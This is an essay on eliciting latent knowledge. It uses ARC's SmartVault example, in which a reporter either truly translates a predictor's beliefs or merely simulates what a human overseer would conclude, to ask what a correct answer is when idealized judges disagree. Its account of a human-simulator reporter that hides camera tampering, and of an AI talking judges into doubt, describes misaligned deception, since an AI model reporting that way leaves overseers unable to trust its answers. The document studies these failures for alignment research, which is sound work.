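# What counts as a correct and honest AI report when idealized judges disagree

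## The reporter, the two world models and the idealized judge

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows about the world, including what its overseers cannot check. A system that predicts the results of complicated plans may come to represent facts that no sensor records and no supervisor notices. Training it to report these facts honestly is hard. Defining the correct answer is also hard, because the AI may represent the world in concepts that no human has, while people ask questions in the concepts they already use. One proposed standard is that the correct answer is the one a hypothetical person would give after fully learning the AI's concepts. But several such people might still answer differently. It is an open question what the AI should report in that case, and whether its report would be honest (matching what the system believes) and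 truthful (matching how things are).

### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner does not know how to operate them, so an AI does. The AI's core component is a *predictor*, a learned model that takes in a camera's recording so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show if the SmartVault carries out those actions. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure tries to find actions whose predicted video looks good.

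A video can look good even though the diamond is gone. A thief might leave a convincing fake on the pedestal, or someone might tamper with the camera, and people who see only the video would rate those outcomes as highly as one in which nothing happened. Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on adding more cameras, partly because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would then be in an arms race with the system that guards the diamond. They would rather use information already inside the predictor. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, then something in its internal state must reflect the tampering.

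The *reporter* is the component meant to read that state. It shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train it is to collect scenarios simple enough for people to be confident about what happened, including some with clumsy attempts at tampering, and reward the reporter for matching their answers. The hope is that it will also answer correctly in scenarios that people cannot follow.

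Two very different reporters could do well in this training. A *direct translator* restates the predictor's picture of what happened in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer. As long as the people who label the data are right, both reporters give the same answers and incur the same loss, the penalty that training tries to minimise. If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator does better because it copies the mistake. A general preference for simple solutions may not favour the direct translator either. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, whose size does not depend on the predictor. The direct translator has to specify how each human concept corresponds to the predictor's internals, and that description can get longer as the predictor grows.

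### Two world models and a translation

Christiano's formal version of the contrast shows what each reporter computes. A human world model has four parts: a set S of possible histories of the world, a probability distribution P over those histories, a set Ω of possible observations, and a function O that gives the observation each history would produce. The histories in S contain things people recognise, such as rigid objects that move around over time. A further function, Answer, takes a question q and a probability distribution over S and returns an answer in ordinary language. Someone who sees the observation ω and reasons from it without error gives

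HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

The AI's world model has the same form, with its own histories S′, its own probabilities P′ and its own observation function O′. Only Ω is common to both, since the person and the AI get the same observations. To answer a question about diamonds, the AI needs a translation c from S′ to S, which might for instance group particles into objects. The answer its owner wants is then

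IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Here the AI reasons in its own model, translates the resulting probabilities into the human model with c, and then applies the ordinary meaning of the question. A direct translator computes IntendedAnswer and a human simulator computes HumanAnswer. The human simulator also uses a kind of translation, which Christiano writes c\*. This translation goes through the observations, mapping a history s′ to what a person would infer from the video that s′ would produce.

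A hacked camera separates the two answers. Suppose the SmartVault sends a series of voltage pulses that corrupt the camera's memory through a quirk of transistor physics unknown to any human, so that the picture of the diamond stays on screen after a thief has taken it. The observation ω contains the log of pulses and the video. To a person the pulses look harmless. Let the person's probability for a perfectly concealed theft, given that log, be one in a thousand, and let the alternative be that the diamond is safe. Both histories produce the same video, so watching it does not shift the odds, and HumanAnswer is that the diamond is in the vault, with probability 99.9%. The AI's model includes the transistor effect. Let its probability for the concealed theft, given the same log, be 98%. The video again changes nothing, and IntendedAnswer is that the diamond is gone, with probability 98%.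 (The figures are only for illustration.)

| History in the AI's world model | What the camera shows | Under c | Under c\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond on the pedestal, camera working | A diamond | Diamond safe | Diamond almost certainly safe |
| Diamond stolen, camera hacked without trace | A diamond | Diamond stolen | Diamond almost certainly safe |
| Diamond stolen behind a fake screen that rips | A ripped screen | Diamond stolen | Diamond almost certainly stolen |

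People can confidently label cases like the one in the bottom row, but both translations lead to the same answer in those cases. Adding more examples of visible tampering to the training data therefore does little to favour c.

Even the intended translation loses information. If the AI tracks bacteria and people have only the concept of being sick, c maps many different bacterial histories to the same history in the human model, where the differences between them appear only as unpredictability in illness. So a report can be correct by this measure and still omit much of what the AI knows.

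### Ontology mismatch

The intended answer depends entirely on c, and in easy cases nobody would dispute what c should be. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person whose model has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The translation checks each point for the diamond and finds which of the person's options includes that point. They also work through a case in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells, while people see only how many cells are alive in large blocks and talk about objects with characteristic sizes and movements. The translator answers a question about such an object by finding the probability that the corresponding pattern of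 cells occurs at the place and time in question.

An *ontology* is the set of basic concepts a person or a model uses to represent the world, and an ontology mismatch occurs when the predictor's concepts do not match human ones. In the textbook example, people think in terms of solid bodies and fluids while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. The AI's concepts can also be higher-level than ours, as when it forecasts events from principles of sociology that never refer to an individual's beliefs or preferences. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's internal structure is neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not contain anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. When ARC announced the report, it named learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty.

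Giving people the AI's model does not solve the problem. One strategy in the report is to search for the change to the human world model that most improves its predictions, then have people answer questions using the improved model. In the worst case, the best predictive model drops "diamond" and "robber", or keeps the labels but changes what they stand for. People using it could predict the video very well but be unable to say whether there was a diamond in the room.

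### The idealized judge

Christiano and colleagues think people could make progress despite this. They compare the situation to one in which aliens who simulate our universe give us the simulation's code and a way to watch it run. Discovering the rules in that code unaided might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people could compare the simulation step by step with the world they know, and once they found the true correspondence, their understanding might "click into place", perhaps within a few years.

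Christiano and colleagues treat this as a hope that needs work. They want an account of how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive. They also want to be convinced that a team with AI assistance could carry out the procedure given enough time, even though nobody expects to have that time. They concede that they cannot precisely specify what the functions in the translation should do, or why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's model and the human model both predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way, and that the right translation goes from the predictor's model to reality and then to the human model.

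The remark about understanding clicking into place suggests a definition of the correct answer, although it is not offered as one. Under this definition, the correct answer is whatever an *idealized judge* would say, meaning a hypothetical person who answers the question after fully learning the predictor's ontology.

This standard and the human simulator both refer to what a human would say, but the two humans have different evidence. The simulated human has the video and the log of actions. The idealized judge understands the predictor's model of events, follows the voltage pulses into the camera's memory, and answers that the diamond is gone. The standard gives some content to c, which otherwise rests only on the idea of a true correspondence. But nobody can consult the judge, so the standard doesn't provide a way to check whether a reporter meets it.

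The definition also refers to a single judge. In Christiano's notation, a judge j who has learned S′ arrives at a translation c_j, and the correct answer under the standard is Answer(q, c_j(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))). The subscript j is unnecessary if every judge arrives at the same translation, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they will.

### The success criterion and its limits

Christiano and colleagues set a more modest criterion for a solution than matching an idealized judge. The trained system should run about as fast, and do its original task about as well, as one trained without a reporter. Above all, it should never give an answer that it "unambiguously" knows to be worse than another. To show that a proposed solution fails, a critic must describe a case where the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows better. Evidence that the model understands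 might be that it can predict how people would answer a wide range of hypothetical questions about the terms involved. The clearest sign that it knows better is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened. Christiano and colleagues don't formally define knowledge, and they leave the final verdict to human judgment.

Christiano and colleagues also restrict the kind of question to what they call *narrow elicitation*. It covers questions that are already meaningful to the person asking, in cases where the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was going on. It excludes cases that depend on how a word is defined, and it does not require the AI to explain concepts that are new to people. They think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety. It is also appealing as a research strategy, because there is little point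 in arguing about odd cases while every known method still fails on plain cases of theft and tampering.

The restriction leaves odd cases without an answer. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a thief who swaps the diamond's atoms for other carbon atoms, one by one, over many years, and sets it aside as a non-central case of robbery. Judges who know where every atom went might still disagree about whether the original diamond is in the vault. If they do, neither "yes" nor "no" is unambiguously the worse answer, so a reporter meets the criterion with either, even if it tells one owner "yes" and another "no".

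Elsewhere in the report, when discussing how to collect better training data, Christiano and colleagues leave disagreement out by assuming that all humans share one world model. Where people understand different things, they suggest gathering labels from many of them, each labelling the cases he or she can follow, and they use "the human model" to mean an "informal combination" whose details they leave open. That is reasonable when one person knows about locks and another about cameras, since each fills gaps in the other's knowledge. Idealized judges have no such gaps, because they already agree on every fact in the predictor's ontology, and any disagreement between them is over how a human word applies to those facts.

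More recent work still assumes a single right answer. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define ELK so that each question asks for the value of one variable in a causal model of the environment. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect during training. The result concerns how to get the correct answer from a system and assumes that there is one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) comes closer to the idealized judge. It describes a method that trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, in order to use the model's knowledge of an "ideal" evaluator in deployment, but it too has only one such evaluator. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that must state its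 latent variables in natural language. This reaches only the beliefs the system can put into words, and the paper acknowledges that ELK is "not fully resolved".

### Four rules for a divided panel

Suppose there is a *panel* of idealized judges whose verdicts count. Each of their translations is *admissible*, meaning that it involves no factual or logical error and respects the settled uses of the human concept. A question is *contested* when the judges answer it differently even though they agree on every fact in the predictor's ontology. There are four possible rules for contested questions.

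- Under supervaluation, the reporter calls a statement true if it is true on every admissible translation, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise.
- Under aggregation, a fixed procedure such as majority voting turns the judges' verdicts into a single answer.
- Under consensus, the reporter answers only where the judges agree and withholds an answer elsewhere.
- Under the fourth rule, the reporter gives every admissible answer, together with the translation that yields it.

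A short search found no work that compares these rules as standards for ELK. The closest work is *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026), which compares supervaluation, majority voting and quota rules as ways of deriving an overall truth-value from several conflicting perspectives. Its examples are vague predicates, ambiguous legal terms and moral disputes. A comparison for ELK therefore has to draw on research on ELK itself, the philosophy of language, and social choice, the theory of how to combine individual judgments into a collective one.

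## How idealized judges come to differ and which of them count

Suppose the SmartVault's own control system has spent years replacing the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms, a few at a time, until none of the originals remain. Christiano and colleagues set aside a version of this case in which a thief replaces the atoms. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, and the predictor's model covers the path of every one. Three idealized judges have learned that model and agree on the whole history. The owner asks them whether each of four statements is true.

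- A: It is the same diamond.
- B: The vault was not interfered with.
- C: Our diamond was kept safe.
- D: A diamond is on the pedestal.

C holds exactly when A and B both hold. The judges answer as follows.

| | A: same diamond | B: no interference | C: our diamond kept safe | D: a diamond is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

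Judge 1 thinks a diamond survives the loss of its atoms if its crystal structure lasts throughout, and takes interference to mean intrusion by an outsider. Judge 2 agrees about the diamond, but counts any change to the vault's contents that the owner did not ask for as interference. Judge 3 shares judge 1's view of interference but thinks of a diamond as a particular piece of matter, and so concludes that the owner now has a different stone. All three accept D, because the new atoms form a diamond crystal and people already call laboratory-grown stones diamonds.

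### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreements between people who have studied a predictor come from mistakes that more study would correct. One person may not have followed the voltage pulses into the camera's memory, or may know about the pulses but not see what they imply. One way to check for such mistakes is to ask the judges questions in the predictor's own terms, such as how many of the original atoms are still on the pedestal. Judges 1, 2 and 3 would all answer "none". If judges give different answers, at least one of them has more to learn and is not yet an idealized judge.

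People can also come to disagree because they learned the same things in a different order. This should not happen with beliefs about facts, since someone who learns E₁ and E₂ and updates by the rules of probability ends up with P(· | E₁, E₂) whichever she learns first. But order can affect how a concept changes. Suppose two people think of a diamond as a lump of matter with a certain structure, and have never had to choose between the matter and the structure. One studies gem fraud first, reads about experts who trace stones by their impurities, and comes to think that a diamond's identity depends on where its atoms came from. The other starts with the physics of crystals and comes to think that a diamond remains the same diamond if its atoms are replaced but its structure lasts. Each later reads what the other read first, finds that her own concept can accommodate it, and sees no reason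 to change. They now know the same facts and disagree about A.

Moral philosophers have found a similar problem in full-information accounts of a person's good. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices between very different lives, such as a secular and a religious one. She asks how we are to compare these lives when each would make us a different person, with different loves and hates. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains the answer given by defenders of the accounts she criticises. They hold that what is good for someone is roughly what that person would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the lives open to them, in imagination as well as intellect. This fully informed self is the person's "Ideal Advisor". An idealized judge is much the same, except that the judge gives verdicts about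 the world and the advisor has wishes about a life.

It is hard to say how the advisor could get all this information without the process affecting her advice. If she lives the possible lives in turn, the early ones may affect how she responds to the later ones, so a different order could leave her with different preferences. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she has to compare lives she no longer remembers. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, quoted in Murphy (1999), raises the related objection that the limitations these accounts remove do much to shape our capacity to value things as we do. Murphy also reports an argument, which he connects with Rosati, that the desires of such a hypothetical self would lack authority over the actual person.

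These objections are about values, and they apply only partly to the diamond. People have used the word "diamond" countless times, and those uses constrain a judge far more than a person's present wishes constrain her advisor. No course of study should lead a judge to say that a stolen diamond is still on the pedestal. The objections apply more directly to words like "safe" and "interfered with", which partly express what the owner cares about.

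Judges can also differ because they became idealized in different ways. "Fully learning" an ontology might mean studying it alone for a thousand years, arguing about it with a thousand colleagues, or taking lessons from an AI. The idea of full learning does not determine which of these is best. Asking the judges does not help much, since people usually approve of the education that gave them their views. If we asked a better judge to choose between the procedures, we would still have to decide how that judge should have learned.

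Having an AI teach the judges carries an extra danger, because an AI that could talk them into doubt could make any question look contested. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues accept that a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to make a human uncertain "under arbitrary conditions", but they hope that methods such as debate would protect against this. Because of this danger, a procedure that would lead a judge to whatever verdict the teacher preferred should not count as learning, even if every statement the teacher made was true.

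The remaining source of disagreement is the concept itself. People learned to use "the same diamond" in a world where the matter and the structure of a stone stayed together. Their past use fits both a rule about matter and a rule about structure, and the two rules give different answers only when someone replaces the atoms. Researchers call the related problem of carrying a goal over from one model of the world to another *model splintering*. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside, describing it as the "other half" of ontology identification, the task of finding the correspondence between the predictor's model and a person's.

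Because of this gap in the concept, the order of learning and the choice of procedure can influence what a judge concludes. Judges who have studied in different ways should still reach the same answer when past use settles a question, but when it doesn't, something else has to determine each judge's answer, and that may be only the order in which the judge read the books.

### Verdicts as evidence and verdicts as the standard

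There are two ways to understand the claim that the correct answer is whatever an idealized judge would say. The judge's verdict could be *evidence* of a fact that does not depend on it. For example, when three surveyors report different areas for the same field, at least one of them is wrong. Or the verdict could be *constitutive*, meaning that it makes the answer correct. If a club's rules say that three officers must agree on a name for its boat, and each proposes a different one, the boat has no name yet and none of the officers has made a mistake.

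The two readings give the same results when the judges agree. When the judges disagree about A, the evidence reading implies that either judge 3 is wrong or judges 1 and 2 are, while on the constitutive reading there may be no fact for anyone to be wrong about. The choice of reading also affects what a probability means. A reporter could reasonably say that A is 60% likely to be true if there is a hidden fact about A, but otherwise the 60% can only be a forecast, for instance of how a randomly chosen judge would answer.

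Christiano and colleagues mostly write as though the evidence reading were right. They hope that people would recognise the true correspondence, and so they assume that there is one. That assumption is plausible for theft and camera tampering. For A, the judges already know everything in the predictor's model, so someone who holds the evidence reading has to say what kind of fact the judges are missing. It would presumably be a fact about what "the same diamond" means.

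The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends *epistemicism*, a view on which facts of this kind exist. It holds that a vague word has a sharp boundary, and that vagueness is our ignorance of where the boundary lies. One argument for the view starts by supposing that "it is the same diamond" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true if it is the same diamond, and false if it is not. So it is not the same diamond, and it is also not the case that it is not the same diamond, which is a contradiction. Epistemicism avoids this contradiction without changing ordinary logic.

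It also has an explanation of our ignorance. People's use of a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If people had used "the same diamond" slightly differently, the boundary might have fallen a few atoms further along, and nobody would have noticed. So someone who guesses correctly about a stone close to the boundary could easily have been wrong, and such a guess is not knowledge. For the same reason, the predictor would not know the answer to A, however well it modelled the atoms and the English language.

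This explanation is more convincing halfway through the replacement than at the end. Halfway through, it is easy to believe that the loss of one atom made the difference and that we cannot find out which. Once every atom has been replaced, moving the boundary by a few atoms changes nothing, and judges 1 and 3 disagree about whether the identity of the atoms matters at all. An epistemicist can still insist that our use of the word favours one of them in some way we cannot detect. But people never had to choose between the two rules when using the word in ordinary life, so it is hard to see how that use could favour either.

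### Newtonian mass

The history of physics contains a real case of this sort. Field (1973), in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference*, asked what Newton's word "mass" referred to, given what we now know from relativity. Newtonian physicists held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and also that its mass is the same for every observer. In special relativity no single quantity satisfies both claims. Relativistic mass times velocity does equal momentum, but relativistic mass depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. Rest mass is the same for everyone, but multiplying it by velocity gives too little momentum. The result falls short by a factor of

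γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light.

A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6c has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kg, since γ is 1.25 at that speed. Its mass increased as it sped up from rest if Newton's word "mass" meant relativistic mass, but not if it meant rest mass. Two physicists could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether its mass, in Newton's sense, increased. At 30 km/s, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two quantities differ by about five parts in a billion, so Newtonian physicists had no practical reason to distinguish them. Field concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two Newton's word denoted.

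Physicists' later habits don't clearly settle the question. Vargas (2009), in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del “masa relativística”*, observes that physics seems to have replaced relativistic mass with rest mass, which he describes as the more intuitive concept and the one used in Newtonian physics. Someone who learns physics today may well translate Newton's word as "rest mass", while a reader of an older textbook might choose "relativistic mass". On the evidence reading, the later preference could be a sign that rest mass was always the better translation. On the constitutive reading, it shows only how physicists later decided to use the word.

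The example is useful because both candidates are well-defined physical quantities, and each preserves a central part of what Newtonians believed. A modern physicist can avoid the problem by saying which quantity she means, but the vault's owner cannot easily do the same, because she asks her question before she knows that anything has happened to the atoms.

### ARC's border cases

Christiano and colleagues discuss several cases in which the correct answer is unclear. In one, people think that miasma causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation people have for such a cluster, Christiano and colleagues want the AI to say that miasma was present, because "miasma" is the human word for whatever really produces such clusters. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say that miasma was not the cause, even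 though people might infer that it was.

A judge who had learned about viruses might instead say that there was no miasma at either party, since bad air does not give anyone flu. That judge would put more weight on what people believed about miasma than on what they used the word to explain. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the concept is rich enough to support unambiguous statements, and think that deciding the right behaviour here is a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

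In another case, an AI makes a strawberry from scratch and puts it on a plate. The proposed approach is to ask why the object is there, and then ask the same question about each part of the answer, without requiring the reporter to decide whether it is really a strawberry. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The manufactured object has no such history. If people have no concepts for the process that made it, the reporter can tell them that something beyond their understanding happened.

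Their version of the ship of Theseus is the example closest to the diamond. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields should still answer "yes" when someone asks whether this is the chair he was sitting on a minute ago. In the human model, the chair looks the same because it is the same chair. Suppose someone secretly replaces the chair, one tiny piece at a time, between 7:05 and 7:06. It may be unclear whether to call the result the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

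In the vault case, then, the judges can disagree about A and B but must agree that the stone looks the same because the control system chose matching atoms. Christiano and colleagues say they care a great deal about this kind of explanation and not much about whether the ship is the same. An owner may still want an answer to A, perhaps because her insurance covers that particular stone.

### Why admissibility needs limits

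The three judges disagree within a narrow range, but many translations depart much further from ordinary meaning. Suppose the predictor is in a different internal state in each of 20 unlabelled scenarios. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns of "yes" and "no" answers to "Is the diamond safe?", a little over a million, and for each pattern some function maps the states to those answers. If none of these states occurs in the labelled scenarios, each function can also match every label. One of these functions gives the human simulator's answers. If "safe" may mean anything, each function is a translation on which its answers are true.

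Mathematical logic has a more general version of this result. Every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") has a model, which is a collection of objects and an assignment of meanings that together make all the sentences true. So if the predictor's state has enough distinct parts to serve as the objects, someone could choose meanings for "diamond", "vault" and "safe" that make any consistent set of answers true of it. If a reporter used meanings chosen this way, its answers could count as true whatever had happened in the vault.

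Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, examines model-existence arguments of this kind along with permutation arguments, which have a stranger conclusion. One of his examples is the claim that there is no fact of the matter about whether "London" refers to London or to Sydney. An interpretation that exchanges the two cities could still fit everything people say. On this interpretation, "London" refers to Sydney, and "is on the Thames" applies to anything whose partner in the exchange is on the Thames. "London is on the Thames" is still true, because Sydney's partner is London. If the interpretation of every other word changes to match, every sentence keeps its truth value.

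Permutations of this kind are harmless to a reporter because two judges who differed only in this way would give the same answer to every question. The harmful interpretations are those that fit the settled cases but change the answers in other cases.

The American philosopher W.V.O. Quine made a related claim about translation between human languages. According to *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* (Bostrom, 1995), the claim is that two translation manuals could each fit all the empirical facts yet translate many sentences in radically different ways, with no fact of the matter about which is right. Each manual works on its own, but alternating between them does not always produce a manual that fits the facts.

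Quine did think a translator has some guidance. If speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears, "rabbit" is a reasonable first guess. The translator can work out words for "and" and "not" by seeing which compound sentences people accept. She should prefer translations that attribute sensible beliefs to the speakers, but not if the resulting grammar would be too complicated for their children to learn. Quine thought no rule could capture these considerations, since nothing determines how much oddity to accept in people's beliefs to avoid oddity in their grammar.

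Bostrom is sceptical of the large claim. He argues that nobody has made a good case for or against it, that indeterminacy in an interesting sense comes in degrees, and that the degree is probably not very high. He also distinguishes radical differences in meaning from small ones, such as whether two uses of "reindeer" cover exactly the same borderline animals. Judges 1 and 3 differ only in the small way, and would agree about nearly every diamond anyone has ever owned. Limits on admissibility should let both onto the panel but exclude a translation on which "diamond" means "egg".

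Usefulness is too weak a limit. Bostrom imagines a program that translates German into excellent English but puts "It is not the case that" in front of every sentence. The program would be very valuable, because a secretary could delete the extra words, but its translations would still be wrong. Likewise, an owner might learn to make good decisions from a reporter that reversed every answer, but the answers would still be false.

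### What natural latents guarantee

John Wentworth and David Lorell's theorem on *natural latents* (2025) approaches the problem from the other side, by giving conditions under which a translation must exist. It concerns two agents who make the same predictions about what they can observe but explain it with different latent variables, meaning variables that they do not observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the observations. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

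- *Mediation*: once the value of the latent variable is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: either part of the observations is enough on its own to determine the latent variable.

If one agent's latent variable L is natural, and the other agent has a latent variable M that satisfies mediation, then L is a function of M. By redundancy, L can be written both as f(X₁) and as g(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is fixed, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent too. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so each value of M goes with exactly one value of L. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result still holds when the conditions are met only approximately, and that without further assumptions no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

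The stone's material is a plausible example. Either of two chips from the stone would be enough to show that it is diamond, and once we know the material, we can learn little more about one chip from the other. A model that accounts for the match between the chips should therefore contain the material in some form, even if it has no single variable for it. This supports the judges' agreement about D. The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions. The owner's predictions may differ from the predictor's because the owner doesn't know about the transistor effect, but an idealized judge who has learned the predictor's model makes the same predictions as the predictor.

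The theorem is less help with A. In a world where nobody replaces atoms, "the same matter" and "the same structure" always have the same value, so either both are natural latents or neither is. Once atoms can be replaced, these two variables, which people had never needed to tell apart, can have different values, and the predictor's model may contain both. Natural latents can rule out disagreement about whether a human variable exists in the predictor's model, but a guarantee that both variables have translations does not determine which one the owner's phrase "the same diamond" refers to.

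### Tests for a place on the panel

These arguments suggest five tests for a judge, or for the translation a judge uses.

1. *Facts.* The judge agrees with the predictor on every question put in the predictor's own terms.
2. *Logic.* The judge's verdicts are consistent. Nobody can accept A and B and reject C.
3. *Settled cases.* The judge agrees with uses of the word that nobody disputes. A diamond is the same diamond after a polish, though it has lost some atoms, and a glass copy is not a diamond.
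4. *One translation throughout.* The judge does not switch between meanings from one question to the next. Someone who thinks of the diamond as a structure when asked about theft, and as matter when asked about insurance, is using two translations.
5. *Explanation.* The human concept corresponds to something that does the same explanatory work. If "the same diamond" explains why the stone looks as it did yesterday, its translation should help to explain that too.

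The fifth test does the most to exclude scrambled interpretations. A function that lists 20 arbitrary states as "safe" can match every label, but it does not explain what those 20 vaults have in common. David Lewis used a similar idea to answer the arguments for inscrutability, proposing that simpler and more natural properties are more eligible to be what our words mean. Williams raises six objections to this reply, and says that his thesis sharpens the original puzzles into "new and deeper challenges" without resolving them. The fifth test is also a matter of judgment, as Quine would have expected. So is the third, because people can disagree about which cases are settled. This is a form of higher-order vagueness, which is a particular problem for supervaluation.

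All three judges pass. A fourth judge who said there is no diamond on the pedestal, because the new atoms never came out of a mine, would fail the third test. A judge who said the stone looks the same because nothing has happened to it would fail the first.

However, the table leaves out a judge who would pass. She thinks of a diamond as a piece of matter, as judge 3 does, and counts any unrequested change as interference, as judge 2 does. She would say no to A, B and C, and yes to D. Treating the other three judges as the whole panel keeps the example small but affects what the panel agrees on. All three accept that at least one of A and B is true. If she joined them, that would be contested too.

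## Treating disagreement as indeterminacy with supervaluation

If the judges disagree about A only because past use of "the same diamond" leaves the question open, the reporter could tell the owner that. Supervaluation makes this a rule. A statement is *supertrue* if it is true on every admissible translation and *superfalse* if it is false on every one. The reporter calls all other statements *indeterminate*.

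### From empty names to vague words

Supervaluation began as a way to handle names that refer to nothing. In *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, van Fraassen (1966) considered sentences such as "Pegasus has a white hind leg", which he saw no plausible reason to call either true or false. A logician could give such a sentence an arbitrary truth-value for convenience. Van Fraassen proposed considering all the arbitrary choices together and keeping what they have in common.

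Take a language with one predicate, F, and two names. The name a refers to something that is F, and b refers to nothing. The facts make Fa true but leave Fb open, so there are two ways to complete the assignment of truth-values, one making Fb true and the other making it false. "Fb or not Fb" is true on both. The supervaluation therefore counts Fa and "Fb or not Fb" as true, and gives Fb no truth-value. The laws of classical logic are true on every completion, so they still hold even though some sentences are neither true nor false.

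*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) applied the method to vague words. Fine counts a vague sentence as true exactly when it is true under every admissible way of making its words precise. Admissible ways respect what the words already mean, whereas van Fraassen's valuations fill the gaps in every possible way. For a reporter, admissible translations take the place of these ways of making words precise. If s′ is a history in the predictor's model and c_j is judge j's translation, a statement is supertrue at s′ when it is true in c_j(s′) for every admissible j.

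The method requires each translation to make every statement either true or false. But a judge who had learned everything might still have no answer about whether A is true. Fine's approach would count every admissible way of completing her translation, including at least one on which A is true and one on which it is false.

### What the reporter says about the vault

The three judges' verdicts give these results.

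| Statement | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Reporter's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same diamond | True | True | False | Indeterminate |
| B: no interference | True | False | True | Indeterminate |
| C: our diamond kept safe | True | False | False | Indeterminate |
| D: a diamond is there | True | True | True | True |
| A or B | True | True | True | True |
| C exactly when A and B | True | True | True | True |
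| A and not A | False | False | False | False |

The reporter gives the same answer for A, which two judges accept, as for C, which only one accepts. It would also call a statement indeterminate if a million judges accepted it and one did not.

Indeterminacy is separate from the predictor's uncertainty about what happened. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictor gives a 98% probability that the atoms were replaced and a 2% probability that a thief left a glass copy. All three judges would say that A and D are false if the stone is glass. The reporter should then say that D is 98% likely to be true and 2% likely to be false, while A is 98% likely to be indeterminate and 2% likely to be false. Testing the stone could rule out the glass copy, but if the atoms were replaced, no test would give A a yes-or-no answer.

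The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* draws the same distinction with the word "obese". A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese may calculate his body mass index to find out, in which case he is borderline only relative to looking. If no inquiry could settle the question, he is an absolute borderline case, and the question itself is incomplete. The judges' disagreement about A is of this second kind if the constitutive reading is right, because they already know everything in the predictor's model.

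A report of indeterminacy can also be informative. Fine imagines that the borderline cases of "bald" are exactly the people with 40 to 60 hairs. Saying that it is indefinite whether Herbert is bald then implies that he has 40 to 60 hairs. On the three-judge panel, A is indeterminate when either the matter or the structure of the stone has lasted, but not both. The owner therefore learns that her diamond has lost one of the two, but not which one.

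The reporter can therefore be wrong to say "indeterminate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking where a snake's tail begins. You can find the tail by following the snake's body down from its rib cage, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer. A reporter that called this indeterminate would be mistaken and might persuade people to stop looking.

The owner also cannot always remove the indeterminacy by explaining what she meant, as she could with an ambiguous word like "bank". She may have had neither the matter nor the structure in mind, and if she chooses one now, she is asking a new question.

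### "Determinately"

The reporter needs a word such as "determinately" to talk about these results. Det(p), read "determinately p", is true if p is true on every admissible translation, and false otherwise. A statement p is indeterminate when Det(p) and Det(not p) are both false.

In the table, Det(A) is false because judge 3 rejects A, and Det(not A) is false because judges 1 and 2 accept A. All three judges can agree about this, because each knows how the others translate. So "A is indeterminate" is supertrue. Judge 1 can say without contradiction that it is the same diamond, but not determinately so.

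### Penumbral connections

Two indeterminate statements can still be logically related, and Fine calls such a relation a *penumbral connection*. He describes a blob whose colour is on the border between pink and red, and that is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and red" and "The blob is pink and small" each join two indeterminate statements with "and". The first is false, because no way of drawing the boundary makes a single shade both pink and red. The second is indeterminate, because some ways of making the words precise make it true and others make it false.

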